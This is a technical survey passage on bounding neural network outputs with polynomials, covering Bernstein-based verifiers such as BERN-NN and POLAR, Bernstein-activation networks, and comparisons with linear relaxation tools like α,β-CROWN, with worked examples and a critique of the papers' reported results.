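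Some trained networks are close to low-degree polynomials on average. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on MNIST and fitted polynomials to it. Degree-2 polynomials explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs on random inputs that imitate the digits. Leaving 5% of the variance unexplained still means a typical error of 22% of the outputs' standard deviation.

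Polynomials look less promising for language models. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, has layers that apply GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh subtracted the best linear fit from such layers and tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7. On the tokens with the largest remainders, the polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Grouping similar tokens and fitting each group separately did not help in layer 9. Balogh's explanation is that neurons in these layers act like switches. These results are evidence against the idea that smooth activations make a layer easy to approximate. They don't rule out a suitable polynomial, because the fits used only 50 combinations of the 768 inputs and the higher degrees overfitted in layer 9.

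Even a polynomial with an excellent average fit would not give a certificate, because a certificate needs a bound on the worst-case error. On [0, 1], the zero polynomial has a root-mean-square error of only 0.0026 against the spike of width 0.00002 from the start of this subject, but it is off by 1 at the tip. Average error is much easier to control in theory. For Gaussian inputs, *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures* (2025) uses polynomials whose degree depends on the desired accuracy but not on the number of input variables. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a fixed ratio of Lipschitz constant to error, the number of random ReLU neurons needed for a small mean-square error grows only polynomially with the number of input variables, while the earlier constructions it cites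 for worst-case error always require exponentially many.

### Piecewise polynomials and rational functions

Using a different polynomial on each piece of the box removes the difficulty with a single ReLU, because a ReLU is just two straight lines. The k-fold tent map still needs many pieces or a high degree when k is large. Telgarsky's 2016 paper proves that a function made of t polynomial pieces of degree at most d crosses the level 1/2 too few times to follow the tent map unless t(1 + d) is at least 2ᵏ + 1. For k = 20, a thousand pieces would still need degree at least 1,048.

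With many inputs, the number of pieces becomes the problem. Vozmishchev's approximation uses a grid of about (L/ε)ⁿ cells, up to a factor that depends on n, which matches the lower bound's growth in L/ε. A ReLU network is exactly linear on each of its pieces, but the creases between them usually run at an angle to the sides of the box. Even the maximum of two inputs has a diagonal crease, which no finite set of smaller boxes can follow exactly. α,β-CROWN already uses case splitting to cut along the creases instead, but the number of cases is still exponential in the worst case.

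A rational function, one polynomial divided by another, can approximate a sharp corner much more closely than a polynomial can. Donald Newman showed this for |x| in 1964. The version in Telgarsky's 2017 paper guarantees that a rational function of degree at most r can approximate ReLU with an error of at most 0.75·e^(−√r). For an error of 0.01, this guarantee requires degree 19, more than the 14 that the best polynomial needs. For an error of one in a million, it requires degree 184, while a polynomial needs about 140,000.

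Bernstein coefficients can also bound a rational function. If the numerator and denominator are written in Bernstein form with coefficients bₖ and cₖ, and every cₖ is positive, the quotient is a weighted average of the ratios bₖ/cₖ, so it lies between the smallest and largest ratio. But a positive denominator can have negative Bernstein coefficients. On [−1, 1], those of x² + 0.01 are 1.01, −0.99 and 1.01, and on [−h, h] the middle one is positive only when h is below 0.1. Newman's denominators come much closer to zero. For degree 19, the denominator is about 2·10⁻¹⁷ at the kink, so rounding errors also become a serious concern.

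The degree again grows with the number of layers. It also grows with the number of neurons in each layer, because adding two fractions multiplies their denominators. For a network with k layers of at most m neurons and suitably limited weights, Telgarsky obtains a degree of order ln(k/ε)ᵏ·mᵏ. The tent map shows that some exponential growth with depth is unavoidable.

Composing simple rational functions avoids much of this difficulty. *Rational neural networks* (2020) uses low-degree rational functions as activations, and *Data-driven discovery of Green's functions* (2022) builds an accurate approximation to |x| by composing several of them. Such a network can stay small while the degree of the function it computes becomes very large. This advantage disappears if we expand the composition into a single fraction. Telgarsky proves that some rational networks with a number of neurons proportional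 to k differ by at least 1/128 on average from every such fraction with fewer than 2ᵏ⁻² terms.

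## Can polynomial bounds be carried through a network neuron by neuron?

A single polynomial that approximates a whole network may need a very high degree, but a ReLU has only one input and one point where its slope changes. We can therefore enclose each neuron between two polynomials and pass these on to the next layer, much as linear relaxation does with straight lines. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this. Its final polynomials lie above and below the network's output everywhere on the input box, so their Bernstein coefficients bound that output without a separate term for approximation error.

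### Two polynomials around one ReLU

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, and let p be the Bernstein approximation of ReLU of degree L on that interval. BERN-NN uses p as the upper bound and shifts it down by p(0) to get the lower bound:

p(z) − p(0) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ p(z).

The upper bound holds because ReLU is convex, meaning that a line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. In the coin-tossing picture, p(z) is the average of ReLU(G), where G is a random grid point with average z. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average, so p(z) ≥ ReLU(z). The same argument shows that the Bernstein approximation of any convex function lies on or above that function, whatever the degree.

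For the lower bound, we need to show that the gap p − ReLU is largest at zero. The Bernstein coefficients of the derivative of p are the slopes of ReLU between neighbouring grid points, which are all between 0 and 1. By the enclosure theorem, the slope of p is also between 0 and 1. As z increases, the gap therefore never shrinks to the left of zero, where ReLU is flat, and never grows to the right, where ReLU has slope 1. The gap is thus at most p(0), so subtracting p(0) from p gives a valid lower bound on ReLU.

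### From one layer to the next

For each neuron, BERN-NN keeps a lower polynomial A and an upper polynomial B in the network's inputs, with A(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ B(x) for every x in the box. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set l to the smallest Bernstein coefficient of A and u to the largest of B. The pre-activation and both polynomials stay within [l, u].
2. If zero lies inside this interval, compute p. Otherwise ReLU is exactly z or exactly 0 on it, and no approximation is necessary.
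3. Substitute. The neuron's output lies between p(A(x)) − p(0) and p(B(x)).
4. Form the bounds for the next layer's pre-activations. For an upper bound, multiply positive weights by upper polynomials and negative weights by lower ones, then add the bias. For a lower bound, do the reverse.

Step 3 is sound because ReLU never decreases. If z ≤ B(x), then ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(B(x)) ≤ p(B(x)), and the lower bound works the same way. No step requires samples or a Lipschitz constant.

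The procedure uses both lists of numbers named after Bernstein. It defines p from the values of ReLU on a grid, which is safe because p provably lies above ReLU, and it computes the bounds in step 1 from the exact Bernstein coefficients of A and B.

Bollig's network for the maximum of two inputs shows the benefit. On the unit box, only the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ can change sign, and it lies in [−1, 1]. With L = 2, p(z) = ((z + 1)/2)² and p(0) = 1/4. Adding the exact x₂ from the other neurons gives the upper polynomial

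(x₁ − x₂ + 1)²/4 + x₂.

The upper polynomial's largest Bernstein coefficient is 5/4, at the corner (1, 1), and the lower polynomial's smallest is 0, so the enclosure is [0, 5/4]. No straight upper line gives a bound below 3/2, so the curved bound halves the excess over the true maximum of 1.

Curved bounds can also be looser than linear ones. Take the tent map 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) on [0, 1]. With L = 2, ReLU(x − 1/2) lies between x²/2 − 1/8 and x²/2. Its weight is negative, so the upper bound for the tent map uses the lower polynomial and becomes 2x − 2x² + 1/2. This polynomial never exceeds 1, but its Bernstein coefficients are 1/2, 3/2 and 1/2, so BERN-NN's upper bound is 3/2. Linear relaxation can use the lower line (x − 1/2)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1, the exact maximum.

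### How the degree grows

If a polynomial has degree D in each input, substituting it into p produces a polynomial of degree LD in each input. The first layer's pre-activations have degree 1, so after h hidden layers the degree in each input can reach Lʰ. With L = 4 and three hidden layers, that degree is 64, and a polynomial in four inputs has 65⁴ Bernstein coefficients, or about 18 million. A layer of 20 neurons needs 40 such polynomials, which take up about 2.9 gigabytes at four bytes per coefficient. With a fourth hidden layer, each polynomial would have about 4.4 billion coefficients.

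The number of inputs limits BERN-NN even before the first ReLU, because it stores every polynomial as a full table of coefficients, and a linear function of n inputs needs 2ⁿ entries. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, that is 2⁷⁸⁴ entries, far too many to store. Linear relaxation stores the same function as 785 numbers.

To limit the degree, BERN-NN can replace its polynomials with linear bounds after every few hidden layers, using an earlier algorithm by Garloff and Smith. The degree then starts again from 1, but the bounds lose their curvature. For the maximum network, the upper polynomial equals 1/4 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 5/4 at (1, 1). A linear function's values at one pair of opposite corners of the square have the same sum as its values at the other pair. A linear upper bound that keeps the maximum at 5/4 must therefore be at least 1 + 1 − 5/4 = 3/4 at (0, 0),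 where the network's output is 0. This looseness carries over into the bounds for later layers. Fatnassi and colleagues set the linearization option to 0 in their comparisons, presumably switching it off, so those results do not show how much linearization loosens the bounds.

### How tight is the band around one ReLU?

Fatnassi and colleagues compare bounds on a single ReLU over the interval [−6, 10] by the area between the upper and lower curves. Their Bernstein bands have areas of 37.5, 28.1 and 16.9 for degrees 2, 3 and 8. These figures are correct. Each band has a constant height of p(0), so its area is 16 times p(0). For degree 2, p(0) is 2.34375, which gives an area of 37.5.

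*BERN-NN* gives the wrong areas for the older methods, listing 80 for both the "triangle" and the "zonotope". The triangle lies between ReLU and the chord, the straight line from (−6, 0) to (10, 10). The area under the chord is 80 and the area under ReLU is 50, so the triangle has area 30. The zonotope lies between the chord and a parallel line through the origin. These lines are 3.75 apart vertically over a width of 16, so the zonotope has area 60. The band between the chord and the horizontal axis is the one with area 80. Both the 2022 preprint and the published version contain the error.

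| Upper bound | Lower bound | Area on [−6, 10] |
|---|---|---|
| Chord | 0 | 80 |
| Chord | Parallel line (zonotope) | 60 |
| Chord | z | 48 |
| Bernstein, degree 2 | Same curve, shifted down | 37.5 |
| Chord | ReLU (triangle) | 30 |
| Bernstein, degree 3 | Same curve, shifted down | 28.1 |
| Bernstein, degree 8 | Same curve, shifted down | 16.9 |

With the correct areas, the degree-2 band is larger than the triangle, and the degree-3 band is only slightly smaller. BERN-NN compares better if we consider what each method can pass to the next layer. The triangle has two lower lines, and CROWN has to use one of them or a line in between, which leaves an area of at least 48 here. The zonotope is the band BERN-NN would use at degree 1.

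### Storing terms instead of coefficients

*BERN-NN-IBF*, by Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues, describes the follow-up tool, which saves memory by using Smith's implicit Bernstein form. This form stores a polynomial with t terms, n inputs and degree at most d in each input as nt(d + 1) numbers instead of (d + 1)ⁿ.

One test used networks with five layers and 25 neurons per hidden layer. With 10 gigabytes of memory, BERN-NN ran out of memory at six inputs, while BERN-NN-IBF handled up to 25 inputs. With 20 gigabytes, the limits were eight and 47 inputs, respectively.

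The saving depends on the number of terms staying small. Multiplying two polynomials multiplies their numbers of terms, and Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues acknowledge that memory use may still be exponential in the worst case, but they write that the number of terms does not grow exponentially in practice. This is surprising for networks with random weights. Squaring a general linear function of 25 inputs gives 351 distinct terms, a second squaring gives up to 23,751, and a third gives up to 13.9 million. A polynomial with that many terms would alone take up about 12.5 gigabytes, so the tool must have limited the number of terms somehow, perhaps by linearizing.

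Finding the smallest and largest coefficients also still takes exponential computation with the implicit form. BERN-NN-IBF computes every coefficient in turn on a graphics processor and keeps only the extremes, which reduces memory use but not the amount of arithmetic.

For boxes on which every input is positive, Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues describe a shortcut that evaluates "only two points" of the coefficient table. Taken literally, this is unsound. For the triangle polynomial from the largest-cut problem, the coefficients at the opposite corners (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are both 0, but the polynomial's maximum is 2. The program may instead find the extremes of each term separately and add them up. That would be sound, but it is term-by-term interval arithmetic, which loses the tightness of the Bernstein form. The experiments suggest that the program does this, because the shortcut changed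 the bounds slightly, and finding the true extreme coefficients would have left them unchanged.

BERN-NN-IBF also has a new lower bound for ReLU. On [l, u], it chooses among 0, z and the quadratic

z(z − l)/(u − l),

whichever leaves the smallest area below ReLU. The quadratic wins when u is between half and twice the size of −l. On [−6, 10] it shrinks the degree-2 band from 37.5 to 26.7, which is less than the triangle.

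However, a smaller band does not always give a better enclosure. For the absolute-value network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], BERN-NN's lower polynomial of degree 2 is x²/2, with coefficients 1/2, −1/2 and 1/2. The new method gives x², which is closer to the network everywhere but has coefficients 1, −1 and 1. The certified lower bound therefore drops from −1/2 to −1, although the true minimum is 0.

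The upper bound is still the Bernstein approximation, which Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues call optimal, although a tighter quadratic exists. On [−1, 1], raising the best quadratic approximation by its error of 1/16 gives an upper bound with half the maximum error of the Bernstein approximation. However, the Bernstein coefficients of this tighter bound would again give a wider enclosure for a single neuron.

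### What the BERN-NN experiments measured

The BERN-NN paper compares BERN-NN mainly with α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that adjusts the slopes of the lower lines but does not split cases. The networks in these comparisons have two to four inputs. On random networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, BERN-NN with L = 4 took 25% less time on average than α-CROWN, and its bounds had a 10% smaller "relative volume".

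This volume is the average gap between the upper and lower bounding functions over the box. It measures how closely the two functions surround the network, which matters for a controller in a feedback loop, but it does not measure the width of the certified output interval. For the absolute-value network, BERN-NN's degree-2 polynomials are 1/2 apart everywhere, while the horizontal lines at 0 and 1 are 1 apart, so BERN-NN has half the volume. But BERN-NN's output interval is wider, at [−1/2, 1], while the lines give the exact range, [0, 1].

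Fatnassi and colleagues also tested six trained controllers, using L = 2 and five boxes for each. SIA (symbolic interval analysis) is a simpler linear method, and POLAR is a polynomial tool for controllers.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Hidden layers | BERN-NN (seconds) | α-CROWN (seconds) | BERN-NN volume | α-CROWN volume | SIA volume | POLAR volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20, 20 | 0.84 | 2.9 | 1.62 | 3.1 | 2.54 | 25.43 |
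| 2 | 2 | 20, 20 | 1.30 | 3.49 | 5.4 | 5.50 | 6.05 | 51.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 20, 20 | 1.09 | 3.54 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 18.81 |
| 4 | 3 | 20, 20 | 1.15 | 3.13 | 6.21 | 17.04 | 9.41 | 33.32 |
| 5 | 3 | 100, 100 | 41.7 | 3.80 | 35.85 | 77.72 | 53.38 | 432.75 |
| 6 | 4 | 20, 20, 20 | 3.25 | 4.10 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 2.03 | 7.00 |

BERN-NN had the smallest volume on every benchmark except the third, where α-CROWN was tighter. The table does not support the abstract's claim of bounds "orders of magnitude tighter" than those of existing verifiers. The largest ratio is about 23, against POLAR, and the ratio against α-CROWN never exceeds 2.8. SIA finished in about 0.02 seconds or less each time. It had a smaller volume than α-CROWN on four of the six benchmarks, probably because α-CROWN tunes its slopes to improve the final bound rather than the average gap.

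The BERN-NN-IBF paper reran these benchmarks, with less favourable results for the original tool.

| Benchmark | SIA volume | α-CROWN volume | BERN-NN volume | BERN-NN-IBF volume | α-CROWN (seconds) | BERN-NN-IBF (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | 3.64 | 1.44 | 1.72 | 2.39 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 9.79 | 8.57 | 9.63 | 9.00 | 2.86 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.84 | 2.88 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 8.55 | 15.87 | 8.92 | 7.16 | 2.67 | 0.30 |
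| 5 | 53.39 | 77.73 | 54.81 | 42.75 | 2.91 | 7.66 |
| 6 | 2.80 | 3.26 | 3.45 | 2.14 | 3.08 | 0.54 |

In the rerun, BERN-NN gave the tightest bounds only on benchmark 1, and SIA's bounds were tighter than BERN-NN's on the last four benchmarks. BERN-NN-IBF gave the tightest bounds on benchmarks 4 to 6, but α-CROWN's were tighter than BERN-NN-IBF's on benchmarks 2 and 3. The results on the first three benchmarks therefore contradict the paper's statement that BERN-NN-IBF "invariably" gave the most accurate bounds.

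The two papers also define volume differently. The second divides the width of the output interval by the volume of the box. These definitions should normally give different numbers, yet several of the papers' entries for SIA and α-CROWN agree almost exactly, such as 53.38 and 53.39 on benchmark 5. At least one definition probably does not match what the program computed, so it is unclear whether these tables compare certified output intervals.

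In other tests, on networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and L = 2, BERN-NN's running time rose slowly as inputs were added, up to seven, and faster after that. A graphics processor handles small tables of coefficients with little delay, but each polynomial has up to 5ⁿ coefficients for n inputs, which is 78,125 for seven inputs and 390,625 for eight. With two inputs, the time grew almost linearly with the number of hidden layers, up to five. At five layers the degree is at most 32, so a polynomial has at most 33² = 1,089 coefficients, and the exponential growth with depth is not yet noticeable.

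On ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, BERN-NN-IBF was also faster than α-CROWN and gave tighter bounds. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. The plotted "true bounds" come from 100,000 sampled inputs, so they may understate the true range.

### Keeping the degree fixed

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids the growth in degree by carrying a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. For each neuron, it approximates the activation by a one-input polynomial of degree k and substitutes the Taylor model into it. It then drops all terms of total degree above k and widens the error interval to cover them.

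For example, suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and we multiply 1 − x²/2, with an error of up to 0.1, by x + x⁴/10, with an error of up to 0.2. Keeping terms up to degree 4 gives x − x³/2 + x⁴/10. The dropped term, −x⁶/20, adds 0.05 to the error bound, and the two original errors add 0.33, for a total of 0.38.

With 12 inputs and k = 3, the polynomial has at most 455 terms, while a full table of Bernstein coefficients of degree 3 in each input would have 16.8 million entries. But anything POLAR moves into the error interval is no longer tracked as a function of the inputs.

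POLAR uses Bernstein polynomials only to approximate the activations. It bounds the pre-activations by interval arithmetic on the Taylor model, not by Bernstein coefficients. For a general activation, it estimates the approximation error from samples and a Lipschitz constant, as ReachNN does for a whole controller. The gap in ReachNN's proof does not affect this estimate, because it arises only for functions of two or more inputs and an activation has one.

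An early draft of *POLAR* illustrates why Taylor expansions alone are not enough, using a sigmoid network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each. The error interval grew to the order of 10²³ in the first hidden layer with Taylor expansions, whereas the final error was 0.132 with Bernstein approximations.

The later version tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial on each activation and keeps whichever leaves the smaller error after substitution. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the Taylor polynomial is closer to the sigmoid but ends with an error of up to 0.0477, compared with 0.0253 for the Bernstein polynomial. The 0.0477 appears to be a mistake. Multiplying the incoming error of 0.1 by the sigmoid's slope of about 0.25 gives 0.025, and the remaining terms add less than 0.001. The Bernstein polynomial's error is still smaller, but only by about 2%.

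POLAR also delays converting errors into intervals. Suppose two errors e₁ and e₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and a layer computes e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, which both lie in [−2, 2]. If the next layer takes the sum and difference again, interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4], but the exact results are 2e₁ and 2e₂, which lie in [−2, 2]. POLAR keeps the matrices that multiply the errors and computes the interval only at the end. The computation then grows quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly.

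The current version of POLAR no longer samples for ReLU. It uses the same band as BERN-NN, written as p(z) − p(0)/2 with an error of p(0)/2 either way. Wang and colleagues adopted this band in POLAR-Express and report one benchmark on which the time fell from 7.1 to 1.8 seconds and the bounds became tighter. The BERN-NN paper describes POLAR as still sampling for ReLU, so BERN-NN's large lead may come from a comparison with an outdated version, although the exact band first appeared in a 2022 competition entry, before the BERN-NN paper came out.

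POLAR verified all 24 controllers from the ReachNN tests in at most 38 seconds each, while the later, faster version of ReachNN succeeded on 20. POLAR also computed 50 steps of a quadrotor with 12 state variables in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0, another tool that carries Taylor models through the layers, took more than five hours for the first three steps.

### How linear relaxation compares

α,β-CROWN remains the strongest general verifier. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year, on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won every edition from 2021 to 2025, according to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, and it placed first again in 2026. *Clip-and-Verify* adds a step to the tool that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the domain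 and speed up the search.

The BERN-NN papers leave this search over cases out of their comparisons, though it can matter more than the shape of the bounds. For the maximum of two inputs, splitting into two cases proves the exact upper bound of 1. BERN-NN's upper polynomial equals 1 + p(0) at the corner (1, 1), so proving a bound of 1.01 without splitting would take a polynomial of degree about 1,600. A verifier could combine BERN-NN's polynomials with splitting, but it would have to recompute their coefficients for every case.

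Polynomial bounds have a clearer advantage when a controller runs in a feedback loop, because they preserve more information about how the control signal depends on the machine's state. Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives, including α,β-CROWN paired with a program for differential equations, and found that POLAR-Express was the fastest and gave the tightest bounds overall.

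Linear relaxation also works for smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh, and Wang and colleagues say α,β-CROWN accepts any continuous activation function. Splitting is less effective for smooth activations because no single cut leaves two straight pieces. If a curve's second derivative is at most M in absolute value, its chord over an interval of width w is within Mw²/8 of the curve. Halving the interval therefore divides this error bound by four, as subdivision does for Bernstein coefficients. Each cut can double the number of cases to check, while a higher-degree polynomial avoids the cut but multiplies the number of coefficients in every later layer.

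## Can the network be built from Bernstein polynomials instead?

The BERN-NN tool of Fatnassi and colleagues leaves a gap between its bounds at every ReLU that can switch, because no polynomial follows the corner of a ReLU exactly. An engineer who has not yet trained the network can avoid this gap by using polynomials as activation functions. Khedr and Shoukry proposed such networks in 2023 and called them DeepBern-Nets. The resulting bounds apply only to networks trained in this form, so an existing ReLU network would have to be replaced.

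### Activations with learned coefficients

A DeepBern-Net has the same weights and biases as an ordinary feed-forward network. In place of ReLU, each neuron applies its own polynomial in Bernstein form over an interval [l, u]:

σ(z) = c₀B₀(z) + c₁B₁(z) + … + cₙBₙ(z).

Training adjusts the coefficients together with the weights. The designer chooses the degree n, which ranged from 2 to 12 in the 2023 experiments.

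The interval [l, u] must contain every pre-activation that the neuron can receive. Each training step therefore begins by computing these intervals from the box of all permitted inputs, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1:

1. Pass the box through the first layer's weights and biases by interval bound propagation, and store the resulting interval for each neuron as its [l, u].
2. Take each neuron's smallest and largest coefficients as the interval for its output.
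3. Pass these output intervals on to the next layer and repeat.

The training step then continues as usual. Once training ends, the network comes with an enclosure of its output over the whole input box.

For a smaller box, such as the images close to one photograph, Khedr and Shoukry use Bern-IBP. It propagates the smaller box in the same way, but before using a neuron's coefficients, it recomputes them on the part of [l, u] that the pre-activation can now reach. It does this with two rounds of subdivision, one for each end of the shorter interval. Suppose a neuron's activation is the cubic z³ + z² − z + 1 on [0, 1], with coefficients 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 2. If the smaller box confines the pre-activation to [0.6, 0.8], the coefficients become 0.976, 1.061, 1.184 and 1.352. They increase, so the enclosure [0.976, 1.352] is exact.

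Khedr and Shoukry also argue that Bernstein activations train more stably than polynomials written in powers of z, whose slopes can explode. They state that the absolute slope of σ never exceeds 2n times the largest absolute value of its coefficients. Their proof omits the division by u − l, so this limit is guaranteed only for stored intervals at least 1 wide. For example, a degree-1 activation with coefficients −1 and 1 on [0, 0.1] has a slope of 20, while the stated limit is 2.

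### What still loosens the bounds

No activation in such a network needs an approximation error bound, because the coefficients describe the activation itself. Two sources of looseness remain.

An activation's Bernstein coefficients can lie outside its range. The polynomial 4z(1 − z) takes values between 0 and 1 on [0, 1], but its coefficients are 0, 2 and 0. A neuron that receives this output would store the interval [0, 2] and use only half of it.

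The larger problem is the dependency between neurons. Take two neurons with the activation σ(z) = ((z + 1)/2)² on [−1, 1], whose coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, and consider the network

σ(x) + σ(−x) = (1 + x²)/2

for x in [−1, 1]. Its output range is [1/2, 1]. Bern-IBP correctly places each neuron's output in [0, 1] and adds the two intervals to get [0, 2]. Both activation enclosures are exact, so all the excess comes from the addition.

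Expanding the whole network into one polynomial in x would avoid part of this excess. Here the expanded polynomial has coefficients 1, 0 and 1, which give the tighter enclosure [0, 1]. But four hidden layers of degree 9 can produce a polynomial of degree 6,561 in each input, so Bern-IBP never expands the network.

### Staying inside the stored interval

If a pre-activation leaves its stored interval, the enclosure theorem no longer applies and a certificate based on the stored coefficients can be false. For example, the activation ((z + 1)/2)² has a largest coefficient of 1 on [−1, 1] but equals 4 at z = 3.

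The 2023 training procedure prevents this by deriving the intervals from the full input box. The algorithm as printed has a small flaw, because it stores the intervals before it updates the weights, so the final intervals come from the weights before the last update. Propagating the box once more with the final weights fixes this. It also changes the network slightly, since the same coefficients now describe polynomials over different intervals, so the developer should measure accuracy afterwards.

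Intervals that cover every permitted image are much wider than ordinary images require. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026), which works on the same kind of network, proves that for inputs drawn uniformly from a box with d coordinates, a first-layer pre-activation's interval can be up to √(12d) standard deviations wide, or about 97 for 784 pixels. At that width, most of a neuron's polynomial would describe values the neuron almost never receives.

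Their image classifiers use the fixed interval [−5, 5] instead. Training penalizes pre-activations outside this interval, which keeps those for the training images inside it. This is weaker than the 2023 method because it doesn't guarantee that pre-activations for other inputs stay inside. A sound verifier must therefore check that each interval it propagates fits inside [−5, 5]. If one does not, the verifier can recompute the coefficients on the wider interval, provided the network evaluates the same polynomial there. For example, the coefficients of ((z + 1)/2)² on [−1, 3] are 0, 0 and 4, so 4 is a correct upper bound.

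### The 2023 experiments

Khedr and Shoukry trained image classifiers on adversarial examples, meaning images altered to cause mistakes. They then tried to prove that no change of at most ε per pixel could alter a correct classification. For comparison, they also tried plain interval bound propagation, which ignores the special form of the activations. It could not prove this for any image in any of the ten combinations of network and ε. The last column below gives an upper limit on the share of images for which a proof is possible, found by attacking each image with 100 steps of gradient descent.

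| Data set | Degree | Parameters | ε | Certified by Bern-IBP (%) | Limit from attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 190,426 | 0.01 | 88.69 | 95.97 |
| MNIST | 4 | 190,426 | 0.03 | 72.12 | 92.53 |
| MNIST | 4 | 190,426 | 0.1 | 65.22 | 75.27 |
| MNIST | 2 | 905,882 | 0.01 | 80.21 | 95.42 |
| MNIST | 2 | 905,882 | 0.03 | 56.49 | 90.57 |
| MNIST | 2 | 905,882 | 0.1 | 72.35 | 78.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 258,626 | 1/255 | 27.74 | 33.53 |
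| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 258,626 | 2/255 | 33.49 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1,235,994 | 1/255 | 28.55 | 42.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 1,235,994 | 2/255 | 14.70 | 36.73 |

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On unaltered images, the two MNIST models were 97.2% and 97.1% accurate, and the two CIFAR-10 models were 46.8% and 54.7% accurate. Some of the certified shares rise as ε grows, which cannot happen for a single network because a larger box contains the smaller one. Each row therefore probably describes a separately trained network, and it is unclear which networks the clean accuracies describe.

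The zeros understate how well plain interval propagation works on ReLU networks, because the formula for a Bernstein activation makes its bounds loose. The identity function z on [0, 1] has the degree-2 Bernstein form z(1 − z) + z². If z lies in [0.4, 0.6], bounding each factor separately gives [0.32, 0.72]. At degree 6 the same calculation gives about [0.13, 1.49], which extends beyond [0, 1]. Bern-IBP gives exactly [0.4, 0.6] at every degree. For an MNIST network of degree 6 and ε = 0.001, the average measured lower bound on the margin between the correct class and its closest rival was 7.05 with Bern-IBP and −2,430 with plain interval propagation.

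A fairer test compares Bernstein networks with ReLU networks of the same architecture. For this comparison, Khedr and Shoukry included the Bern-IBP bounds in the training objective. They took the ReLU results from a published benchmark, using the best verification method for each network. Each cell gives the certified accuracy in per cent, with the Bernstein network first.

| Architecture | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
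|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected a | 72 / 68 | 31 / 25 | 38 / 33 | 28 / 27 |
| Fully connected b | 86 / 85 | 57 / 54 | 39 / 37 | 26 / 25 |
| Fully connected c | 80 / 80 | 51 / 22 | 36 / 32 | 31 / 30 |
| Convolutional a | 95 / 95 | 82 / 88 | 45 / 46 | 31 / 34 |
| Convolutional b | 95 / 94 | 77 / 85 | 49 / 49 | 37 / 35 |
| Convolutional c | 87 / 89 | 72 / 87 | 38 / 51 | 32 / 38 |

Bernstein networks did better in 13 of the 24 comparisons and ReLU networks in 8, with 3 ties. All 8 ReLU wins were on convolutional networks, including every comparison for the largest one. Convolutional networks also had the highest certified accuracy in every column, so ReLU was ahead in many of the cases that matter most.

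Khedr and Shoukry call these results state of the art in the preprint, but in the published version they write that they do not claim the best results on these data sets. They followed the benchmark's simplified training, which uses a fixed number of epochs and does not increase ε gradually. Gowal and colleagues had already certified about 92% of MNIST images at ε = 0.3 in 2018 using ReLU networks and plain interval bounds, ten percentage points more than the best Bernstein network here.

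Computing the stored intervals also lengthens training by 0.2 to 5 times the original time, depending on the polynomial degree and the size of the network.

### Searching backwards from an output

Bern-IBP takes a box of inputs and encloses the outputs, while BernBRS takes a set of outputs and looks for the inputs that lead to it. BernBRS returns an inner set, in which every input is proved to reach the chosen outputs, and an outer set, which contains every input that reaches them. Inputs in the outer set but not in the inner one remain undecided.

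Albool and Shoukry again use linear bounds, even though the activations are polynomials, because Bern-IBP's intervals lose the dependence on the input and a polynomial for the whole network has far too high a degree. Linear bounds keep part of that dependence and take little computation, and the resulting input sets are defined by linear inequalities.

Bernstein coefficients make such lines easy to find. Let c₀, …, cₙ be an activation's coefficients on the interval the neuron can currently reach, and let s be the slope of the line joining the activation's endpoints.

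1. Place n + 1 evenly spaced points ξ₀, …, ξₙ on the interval. The Bernstein coefficients of the function sz are sξ₀, …, sξₙ.
2. Subtract to get eᵢ = cᵢ − sξᵢ. These are the Bernstein coefficients of σ(z) − sz.
3. By the enclosure theorem, σ(z) lies between sz + min eᵢ and sz + max eᵢ.

For ((z + 1)/2)² on [−1, 1], the slope is 1/2 and the differences are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, so the activation lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. In the two-neuron network above, the terms x/2 and −x/2 cancel, and the enclosure shrinks from [0, 2] to [0, 1]. BernBRS also computes the differences on each half of the interval, which raises the lower line to z/2 + 1/4 and gives the exact range, [1/2, 1].

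The vertical distance between the two lines is at most a constant times the square of the interval's width. For degree 9, the constant is 9/32 times the largest absolute Bernstein coefficient of the activation's second derivative. Halving a neuron's interval therefore reduces the distance between its two lines to about a quarter.

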